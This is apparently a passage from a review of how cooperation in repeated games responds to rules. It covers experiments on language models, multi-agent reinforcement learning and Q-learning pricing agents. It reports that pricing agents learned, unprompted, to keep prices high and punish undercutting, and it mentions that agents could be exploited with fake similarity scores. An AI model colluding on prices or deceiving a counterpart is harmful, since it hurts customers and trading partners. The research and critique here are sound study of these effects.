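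In a 1978 experiment with people, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895, and first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent. Using data from later experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that the same change, with the same payoffs, would raise cooperation among inexperienced players from 49 to 62 per cent. The levels are far apart, perhaps because Roth and Murnighan used computerised opponents and gave a prize only to the best player, but the increases of 17 and 13 points are similar. By the fifteenth repeated game, the estimated increase is 61 points. The level of cooperation and the size of the effect therefore vary, but a higher continuation probability increases cooperation across laboratories, instructions and payoffs.

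Applying such a mechanism elsewhere requires checking that its conditions hold there. In the earlier example of a purchasing agent and a late supplier, permanent retaliation is a sensible threat only if the two expect to keep trading. It does needless damage if deliveries are sometimes late by accident, and it is a weak threat if the supplier can easily sell to someone else. An analyst can check these conditions in a market without building a replica of it.

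A change in the rules affects the result only if the agent responds to the new incentive. GPT-4 played the same way when Akata and colleagues varied the continuation probability, so not even the direction of the effect seen in people carried over to that model. The calculations in this section describe what is rational for a player that cares about points and takes the rules into account. Only experiments that change the rules can show whether a given language model is such a player.

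## How language models respond to changed rules and changed wording

Two experiments can report different cooperation rates for the same language model because the games have different rules, because the rules are the same but the prompts are worded differently, or because the researchers use different programs and formulas to turn the model's text into a cooperation rate. A purely self-interested player would respond only to the rules.

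### The length of the game

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments modelled on Axelrod's and varied the chance that a match ends after each round. The four core tournaments each began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs (such as tit-for-tat and Grim), an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and then the best-scoring strategies gained copies at the expense of the worst. The prompt stated the chance of a match ending after each round, which was 10 or 25 per cent in these tournaments and 75 per cent in a later stress test. With the conventional payoffs they used, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium at 10 or 25 per cent but not at 75 per cent.

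The language models almost always survived, but their styles differed. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, exploiting cooperative opponents and retaliating against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was catastrophic in hostile conditions. In one tournament, Gemini overwhelmed the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals. The evidence for the styles is better than the evidence for the rankings, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each core tournament only once and an agent's survival depends on who else is in the population.

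The models also explained their moves, nearly 32,000 times, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that reasoning about the horizon and the opponent was instrumental to the decisions. But a model can mention the horizon and still misjudge it. In one published rationale, Gemini defects in round four because the opponent has defected twice and the game has a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. The opponent was generous tit-for-tat, which defects only in reply to a defection and forgives one defection in ten, so Gemini had provoked both defections. Assuming Gemini also defected in round three, cooperating from round four onward would have earned it an expected 9.3 points, compared with 5.6 for defecting from then on.

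A model's tournament results depend on its opponents' strategies as well as its own. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by asking each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, labelled the options L and R, and told the models to answer with a single letter. When the prompt said only that the game had "several rounds", all five models produced strategies that cooperate with a copy of themselves.

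The researchers then told the models the probability that the game ends after each round, setting it at 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers at every probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability rose, which is the direction theory predicts, but neither produced an equilibrium strategy at any of the four settings. Llama played Grim throughout, which is an equilibrium strategy at all four. Whether a model plays an equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't show whether it responds to the incentive, and testing that requires more than one termination probability.

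Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. In one version they told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, and every model cooperated throughout. When they instead told the models that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the other four models still cooperated in every round. Cooperating in a known last round is a more basic failure than not doing backward induction, because defecting there gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

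The models did better when the researchers varied x, the amount a player gives up by cooperating, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection paid x, a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got 0. By the formula for Grim, cooperation then requires a continuation probability of at least x/10. GPT-5 forgave readily when x was low and came close to always defecting when x was very high. Gemini and GPT-4o also moved to harsher strategies as x rose. Claude kept the same strategy at every value below 10, the point at which cooperation no longer produces any joint gain. A model can respond sensibly to one incentive but not to another. GPT-4o's strategy tracked x fairly well but changed erratically with the termination probability.

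### Reputation, mediators and contracts

A larger change to the rules is to give players a new way to secure cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such mechanisms across six models and four social dilemmas. Two of the dilemmas were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The third was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The fourth was the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to maximise its own points.

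The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what the players get if all defect and 100 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Rule added to the single-round game | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation: a new partner each round, whose record includes the records of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation: a new partner each round, with only that partner's own record | 32% |
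| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation: players may let a third party choose for them | 70% |
| Contract: players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

Equilibrium theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided the continuation probability is high enough in the mechanisms that have one. They show something similar for the simpler version of reputation. Constant defection is also an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms.

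One likely explanation is that the two best mechanisms, mediation and contracts, can make trust unnecessary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. A mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player does not delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never loses by delegating, whatever it expects the other to do. A contract under which a lone defector transfers 1.5 points to the cooperator has a similar effect, because cooperating then earns more than defecting against either move. Under repetition and reputation, by contrast, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other players will react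 to it in the right way. Consistent with this explanation, 58 per cent of the models' written justifications in the reputation games mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended or would do.

How well the mechanisms worked also depended on the models using them. Under mediation, GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable", and it captured only 24 per cent of the gain. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114 per cent, which is possible because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn most. After 1,000 steps, repetition, mediation and contracts each yielded about 99 per cent or more of the gain. Without a mechanism, the share fell from 7 to 2 per cent. A rule's effect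 on a mixed population today may therefore differ a good deal from its effect after users have switched models in response to the results.

In additional runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the continuation probability at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and found that cooperation under repetition hardly changed. This is weaker evidence of a departure from theory than the similar insensitivity of Claude and Llama, because with these payoffs the thresholds for Grim and tit-for-tat are both 0.5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at all three values. The result for reputation is harder to reconcile with the incentives, because the models cooperated more when another round was less likely.

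Tewolde and colleagues ran only three repeats of each combination of models, game and mechanism, so they base their conclusions on aggregate results. Their ranking of mechanisms is therefore more reliable than the result for any one combination.

### How much of the past a model sees

Tit-for-tat needs to know only the previous round, so a player that can see more of the past could simply ignore it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that many language models do not. They let two or three copies of a model play for up to 500 rounds, told them that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and varied the number of earlier rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. They tested seven models on the same four types of game as *CoopEval*, with three runs per setting. The models had to reason in writing before each move. Some of the cooperation rates were:

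| Model and game | 1 round remembered | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 0% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

For two models, the effect of long memory on cooperation in one toy game would not have predicted its effect in another, even with the same kind of prompt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, long memory undermines cooperation in GPT-OSS-20B but not in Gemma-3-12B, yet Gemma's cooperation collapses in the Trust Game. The larger GPT-OSS model likewise stops cooperating in the public goods game, which its results in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not have predicted.

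Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed and the other 10 as immune. The cursed cases vary widely. When memory grows from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B falls from 93 to 7 per cent in the Trust Game, while Mistral-7B falls only from 38 to 35 per cent. Some of the immune cases do not show whether the model would tolerate a long memory of defections. If all the players cooperate in every round, as Gemma's did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a longer record contains only more cooperation. To test such a model, the researchers would have to introduce defections, as Akata and colleagues did with their one-time defector.

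The content of the record seems to matter more than its length. In the Trust Game with 80 remembered rounds, Liu and colleagues replaced the 78 oldest with invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt covered as many rounds as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This suggests that the decline in cooperation reinforces itself, because one defection provokes another and both stay in a long memory for dozens of rounds.

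The models' written reasoning also changed with longer memories. Words about trust and sustained cooperation became rarer, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as frequent. To test whether a focus on the future protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 remembered rounds, its cooperation rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma. The transfer to games outside the training data is impressive, but it does not show that forward-looking reasoning caused the gains. The researchers selected the examples by their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general.

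Another test removed the written reasoning. With 80 remembered rounds of the Trust Game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it had to reason first and 100 per cent of the time when it gave only its decision. Liu and colleagues say that reasoning amplifies the curse, which holds in this case and several others, but not in all of them. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B earned more with reasoning than without it at the same memory length. Without reasoning, it earned exactly what players get when nobody contributes.

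Tewolde and colleagues also varied memory in *CoopEval* and found that it made no difference to cooperation under repetition. This is compatible with *The Memory Curse*, because *CoopEval* compared windows of two, three and four rounds, and most of the decline in *The Memory Curse* comes with longer ones. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 85 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a window of three rounds and 36 per cent with five, so Liu and colleagues might have reported a mild effect if they had stopped at three.

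### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

All the changes so far give a rational player new options, information or incentives. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does none of this. The multiplier cancels out of the threshold for Grim, (T − R)/(T − P), and out of every comparison a player makes between strategies, so the game has the same equilibria whether the payoffs are in cents or dollars.

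Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this as a test, because theory predicts an effect of exactly zero. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had ten announced rounds and a story about a criminal interrogation. The numbers were penalties to minimise: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector against 10 for the cooperator. They multiplied these by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, for 10,000 games in total. These are the lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten factors:

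| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the factors among the games thousands of times, which almost never produced differences as large as the real ones. Grok and GPT cooperated more as the payoffs grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaged across the five models, the difference is only 15 points, smaller than for three of the models individually. Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, and raising the payoffs above it had no consistent effect.

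People also respond to stakes, but the effect is usually small and usually appears when the amounts are large relative to their income. The models reacted most where the numbers were tiny, so they probably don't simply reproduce a human response learned from text. They may handle decimals differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues tested one version of this idea on Gemini by writing payoffs to three decimal places instead of two, which changed cooperation by about 1 point. Changing the factor from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by about 10 points. The number of decimal places therefore doesn't explain the effect, at least for this model. Another possible explanation is that small numbers have less influence relative to the surrounding text, since the story and instructions stay the same while the payoffs change.

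Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that models responded to payoffs in a more orderly way. They told models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and then had them play a single round. Suppose a player thinks that, if it switched from cooperating to defecting, the other would switch too with probability b. Switching then earns bP + (1 − b)T on average, so cooperating is at least as good when b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This matches the threshold for Grim, with similarity in place of the chance of another round. With the study's payoffs, the threshold is 1/2. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated from some point between 60 and 80 per cent upwards. When the researchers changed the payoffs, behaviour changed largely in line with their formal model.

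The formula implies that multiplying all payoffs by the same factor should make no difference, which seems to conflict with the results of Han and colleagues. This may partly be because the two groups tested different sets of models. Grok 4.20 was by far the most sensitive model in the scaling experiment. Kundu and colleagues included it among the nine models they first tested, but left it out of their experiments with changed payoffs. Those experiments did include Claude Haiku 4.5, the least sensitive of the five models in the scaling experiment.

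The models also started from different rates of cooperation. Without a similarity score, every recent model that Kundu and colleagues tested defected essentially every time, so the cooperation rate couldn't fall and only a strong influence could raise it. The models in the scaling experiment were mostly in the middle of the range, where a small influence can change many decisions. The prompts in the scaling experiment also contained more text that could interact with the numbers, including the interrogation story and a line telling each agent that it was cooperative or selfish. Kundu and colleagues used a plain description of a single round, and found that more reasoning effort brought the models closer to the formula. Han and colleagues suggest removing the story or the personality line while keeping the payoffs, which would show how much of the difference comes from the surrounding text.

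### The same rules in different words

Language models can change their strategy when a prompt's wording changes, even when the rules stay the same and a rational player would have no reason to switch. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt already stated that the final reward is the total number of points. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched from strategies that cooperate with a copy of themselves to defecting almost always. Llama switched to Grim, and GPT-5 kept a strategy that still cooperated under some conditions. The added sentence probably leads the models to treat points as the only thing that matters, which game theory assumes from the start but the basic prompt apparently did not convey.

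Studies give models different instructions, which makes their results harder to compare. *CoopEval* told its models to maximise their own points, *The Memory Curse* told them to aim for long-term rewards, and Pal and colleagues' basic prompt described the reward but gave no further goal. Differences in cooperation rates between the three may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the models and games.

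Pal and colleagues also tried instructions that changed more than the wording. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models defected constantly, though GPT-5 and Llama showed some hesitation in the first round. This instruction gave the models a new objective, so the change in their behavior shows that they follow instructions and isn't evidence of instability.

The sentence that introduces a rule can affect a model's behaviour more than the rule itself. In the basic version, where the prompt mentioned "several rounds", Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 after the other player had exploited it. When the prompt stated a termination probability, Llama never cooperated after being exploited, whether the probability was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. An experimenter who compared only the basic prompt with the 50 per cent version would have concluded that Llama responds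 to the shadow of the future, meaning the prospect of further rounds.

In the scaling experiment, each agent also received a one-line persona in the language of the prompt. The English versions were "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish". The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means that the models cooperated more often under the selfish persona.

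| Model | When no payoff exceeded 1 | At larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen's response to the persona is very large and in the wrong direction at every scale. Han and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences in how developers train their models to follow instructions. The story may also contribute, since a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation helps the police, which in the original dilemma means betraying the other prisoner. The experiment does not test this explanation, but if it is right, Qwen did follow the persona, and the mismatch came from the researchers' label for the action.

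The reversals in Claude and Gemini show that the effects of wording and payoffs don't simply add up. Both models act as their personas instruct when payoffs are above 1, but not when payoffs are fractions. A researcher who tested only one of these ranges could not discover from their own data that the result depends on the units.

The language of the prompt also had uneven effects. For every model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates across the ten payoff factors was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The gap was largest in English for four of the five models. The language that produced the most cooperation varied from model to model. Because the translations also differed in phrasing, these results can't support claims about culture, though they do show that the models respond to the particular prompt.

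Kundu and colleagues encountered the problem while designing their experiment. Their first prompt told a model that it was X per cent similar to its opponent. In their reasoning, models interpreted this in at least three ways, as a general resemblance, as the chance that the two answers would match, or as the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. These interpretations imply different best replies, so the researchers rewrote the sentence until one predominated. Even then, some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same quantity as a difference instead of a similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some cases when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

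The models' cooperation depended surprisingly little on whether the similarity score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including exam questions, moral dilemmas, and random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random tests as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the reported similarity was 100 per cent. The orderly response to similarity scores is therefore partly a response to any number labelled as similarity, whether or not it is informative. In a real market, an agent could exploit this by sending its counterpart a made-up score.

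Broader claims about a model need more of these checks. A researcher who reports only that GPT-5 defected in the last round under one prompt just needs to repeat the runs. To claim that GPT-5 anticipates the end of a game, the researcher should at least reword the prompt, relabel the options and change the number of rounds. To call a model cooperative without qualification, the researcher would also need to vary the payoffs, memory, persona and language. Most of the models in these experiments would fail these tests, which would still cover only toy games.

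### Errors in the instrument

A cooperation rate can also change because of how researchers record and score the answers. A program called a parser finds the chosen option in a model's reply. In the scaling experiment, when the parser couldn't interpret a reply, the program asked again up to twice and then recorded a defection, so a confused reply would look the same in the data as a deliberate defection. Han and colleagues required these substitutions to stay at or below 2 per cent in each collection run. They confirmed that none of the 40,000 decisions by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite needed one, but they had not kept the records needed to check the other models.

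Contrary to what they argue, the substitutions could create differences between payoff factors, not only shrink them. If the models' replies were harder to interpret at the smallest payoffs, for example, the recorded defections there would produce a difference where none existed. The 2 per cent limit makes this effect far too small to explain Grok's 64-point difference. This explanation is harder to rule out for Claude's 8-point difference, because the limit applies to a whole run and the failures could be concentrated at a few payoff factors.

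Prompts can also contain mistakes. The Arabic and Chinese versions in the scaling experiment list the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. If a model took the numbers as rewards, the option counted as cooperation would give it 10 instead of 6 when the other player defected, and 2 instead of 0 when the other player cooperated. A purely selfish model would then choose that option every time. Han and colleagues kept the mistake to match the prompts of an earlier study, and they warn against comparing cooperation levels between languages. Comparisons within a language are safer because the mistake is the same at every payoff factor, though its effect may still depend on the size of the numbers.

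Researchers who score a model against an equilibrium must also choose which version of the game to assume. Pal and colleagues checked the strategies from their basic prompt against two versions. If the game never ends, all five are equilibrium strategies. If it has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are. The prompt mentioned only "several rounds", so it does not settle which version applies. The same answers could therefore be reported as showing that all leading models play equilibrium strategies or that most of them fail to.

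Faults in the analysis can reverse the sign of a finding. To measure reciprocity, one might take a model's cooperation rate after it defected and its partner cooperated, and subtract its rate after it cooperated and its partner defected. These two situations also differ in the model's own last move, which models tend to repeat. Han and colleagues show that the difference in rates equals the effect of the partner's last move minus the effect of the model's own. For Grok, these effects are 19 and 69 percentage points, so the difference is −50, which suggests that Grok punishes cooperation even though it cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated.

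Strategy labels need the same care. When Han and colleagues matched each ten-round game to the closest of four classic strategies, 95 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not fit any of the four exactly, so they describe the labels as resemblances. *The Memory Curse* counts a combination of model and game as immune if cooperation is at least 95 per cent at every memory length. In the published results, only nine of the 28 combinations meet this criterion, even when only memories of two rounds or more are counted. The paper reports ten. The tenth is presumably Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game, where cooperation drops to 90 per cent at ten remembered rounds and recovers to 98 per cent at eighty.

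## Agents trained by trial and error in new worlds and real markets

Results from reinforcement-learning agents can fail to transfer because training rewards an agent only for what works in its own environment with its own partners. Suppose two agents learn to pass each other in a corridor. If both happen to keep left, they stop colliding, earn the reward every time and have no reason to try anything else. Either one will collide with an agent that learned to keep right with a different partner, even though both pairs had perfect scores in training.

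Researchers call this overfitting. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* why it is a particular problem in cooperative games. When an agent trains against a copy of itself in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, its opponent exploits any weakness, so both have to keep improving. In a cooperative game with several equilibria, however, neither agent gains by leaving the first one they reach.

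### New partners in a familiar world

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this kind of failure. Each test scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical part of an artificial world, including its map, objects and rules of movement, with a background population of other agents. The researchers train these other agents separately and keep them away from the agents under test until the test begins. The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and most substrates had around eight players.

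Several of the substrates turn toy games into small worlds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, eight players walk around a map and collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting. When two of them interact, the items they carry determine their payoffs through the usual matrix. The agents see only a small window of coloured pixels and have to discover the rules themselves.

Testing a learning algorithm takes four steps:

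1. A group of agents, one for each player in the substrate, trains together for a billion steps.
2. The researchers build the background population by rewarding other agents for particular events and joining the resulting behaviours with simple code. In Clean Up, where berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, one such bot cleans only while other players do.
3. The researchers put trained agents and bots into the same substrate. The trained agents can no longer learn.
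4. They average the rewards of the trained agents and convert the result to a scale from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best.

In some scenarios, the trained agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. In others, they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots' conventions. A third kind of scenario has no bots and fills every place with copies of a single trained agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

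Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that maximised the agent's own reward and a prosocial version that maximised the group's average. In the worlds based on Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish ones with their training partners. With strangers, they scored closer to random play, a weakness that the training scores did not show. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

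Prosocial agents also did worse on average across the whole suite, but they were the only agents that did significantly better than random in Clean Up. In one substrate, where players must keep two chemical cycles running, agents trained with one of the algorithms did well in most tests but badly alongside copies of themselves. Some of them had specialised in one job and relied on others to do the rest.

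These scores come from algorithms that were current in 2021, and some are little evidence of whether skills transfer. In the cooking worlds, no agent learned to beat random play even with its training partners, so there was no skill to transfer. The test also uses the same worlds as training, so a high score, even from a newer algorithm, would be evidence of transfer to new partners but not to new worlds.

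### Training across many worlds

Jha and colleagues changed both the agents' partners and their environment, starting with a very small game. Two agents begin on opposite sides of a grid that contains two green squares. They lose a point with each step and earn 3 points whenever they stand on different green squares. Agents that train with a copy of themselves on one fixed layout settle on which agent goes to which square, and then fail with partners they haven't trained with. Training one agent with a varied population of partners, a common remedy, helped on the fixed layout, but these agents failed when the squares and starting positions moved.

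Cross-environment cooperation, the paper's alternative, varies the world instead of the partner. The agent trains only with itself, while the starting positions and green squares change in every episode. Jha and colleagues then tested it with unfamiliar partners on the fixed layout, which they had excluded from training. It scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an agent that responds perfectly to its partner. A plausible reason is that a memorised convention such as "I go up" stops working once the squares move, so the agent has to learn to respond to where its partner is going.

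The larger experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver a dish in a cramped kitchen. Earlier studies had used at most five hand-built kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable ones, and gave every method 3 billion steps of training. On 100 new kitchens, the agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored zero every time, including those trained with methods designed to prepare them for unfamiliar partners. The cross-environment agents could still cook with unfamiliar partners in the new kitchens. Further training in one kitchen raised their scores in that kitchen but lowered their scores in the new ones.

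Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in each of two kitchens. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, but they outscored agents that had trained there with a population of partners. They scored lower than E3T, the best existing method for a single kitchen, which had also trained there. However, the players rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often.

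This is good evidence of transfer, but only between fairly similar environments. All the kitchens share the same moves and rewards and differ only in layout. Both cooks also receive the same reward, so neither has an incentive to defect, and the experiment doesn't test for the exploitation seen in Melting Pot. How researchers vary the training worlds also matters. Jha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ruhdorfer and others that also trained agents across many kitchens, without excluding impossible ones, and found that the agents did poorly with new partners in new kitchens.

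Competition doesn't fully protect agents against overfitting either. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched systematically for situations in which a leading football-playing agent fails, and found a varied set. Samvelyan's remedy for two-player zero-sum games is to vary the opponent and the environment together, choosing pairs from which the agent still has much to learn.

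### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Pricing is a useful test of whether results from simple games hold in complex environments, because researchers have studied it both in simulation and in a real market. Competing sellers face a social dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the others, but they all earn more if they cooperate by keeping prices high, which in this case means colluding.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and the cheaper product attracts more customers but not all of them. If the sellers played only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, a markup of 0.47 over cost. A monopolist that owned both products would charge roughly twice that markup.

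Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. There are 15 possible prices and therefore 225 combinations of last period's two prices. For each combination, the table holds an estimate of the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices, which makes 3,375 cells. After every period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

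The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ is the weight on future profit and plays the same role as the continuation probability in an iterated game. The program tries a random price with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far, and otherwise picks the price with the highest value in the table. It starts with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to collude, and it can communicate with its rival only through prices.

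Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let almost all of them continue until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πN is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and πM is the profit under full collusion. A value of 0 means normal competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. It was 85 per cent in the case the researchers studied most closely. With three sellers it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

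High prices alone don't establish collusion, because sellers that haven't learned that undercutting is profitable would also charge them. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what happens when retaliation can't work. Sellers with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. When the discount factor δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent, and the coarse price grid alone could account for a gain of about 12 per cent.

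To test directly for punishment, the researchers also took control of one seller after prices had settled and made it undercut the other for a single period. The rival, still following its learned strategy, cut its own price in the next period. In most cases both then returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the original cut. The initial undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After small cuts, both sellers went below the price the researchers had imposed, which is hard to explain as a mechanical drift back to the old prices.

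None of the sellers learned Grim, the strategy of permanent retaliation that GPT-4's play resembled. Both sellers try random prices during training, so under Grim one of them would eventually have set off a price war that neither could end. Training therefore rewarded strategies that recover from such accidents.

### Learning time, exploration and the choice of algorithm

One objection is that the sellers learn too slowly for real markets. In the middle of the grid, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulated market first.

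They tested the second reply by pairing trained sellers with new rivals and switching off random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The sellers had overfitted to each other, much as Melting Pot's agents had overfitted to their training partners. With further learning, the gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level. Training in advance therefore saves time, but a firm can't expect its program to collude with an unfamiliar competitor immediately.

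Exploration is expensive as well as slow. In the main case, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so after 100,000 periods a seller still picks its price at random about two times in three. Few firms would accept that in a live market. Calvano and colleagues found collusion across the whole grid of α and β values, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting. But they chose those values for the sellers, and a real firm would choose its own with its competitor in mind.

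Critics have also argued that competitors could exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found that once the programs had finished learning, a seller could usually gain less than half a per cent by switching to the best reply to its rival. They leave open whether a competitor could exploit a program that is still learning.

The choice of algorithm is the hardest objection to answer, because firms rarely disclose what they use. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it has few parameters and economists can interpret them. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that giving Q-learning sellers the information that customers buy less at higher prices can change the outcome substantially. *Institutional AI* (2026), reviewing this literature, adds that the stability of high prices depends on the timing of moves and on what sellers can observe.

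Changes to the market also weaken the result. When a third seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. These could matter a lot, because a rival would have to guess whether a price cut was a break from collusion or just reflected lower costs.

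### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data because Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, but they had to infer which stations had bought the software.

Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary with the same title, describe how they did this. They looked for abrupt changes in four habits of each station:

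- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how it responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

The researchers counted a station as having adopted the software if its largest breaks in at least two of these habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

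Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of adoption from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign that the brand's headquarters was supporting adoption. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage.

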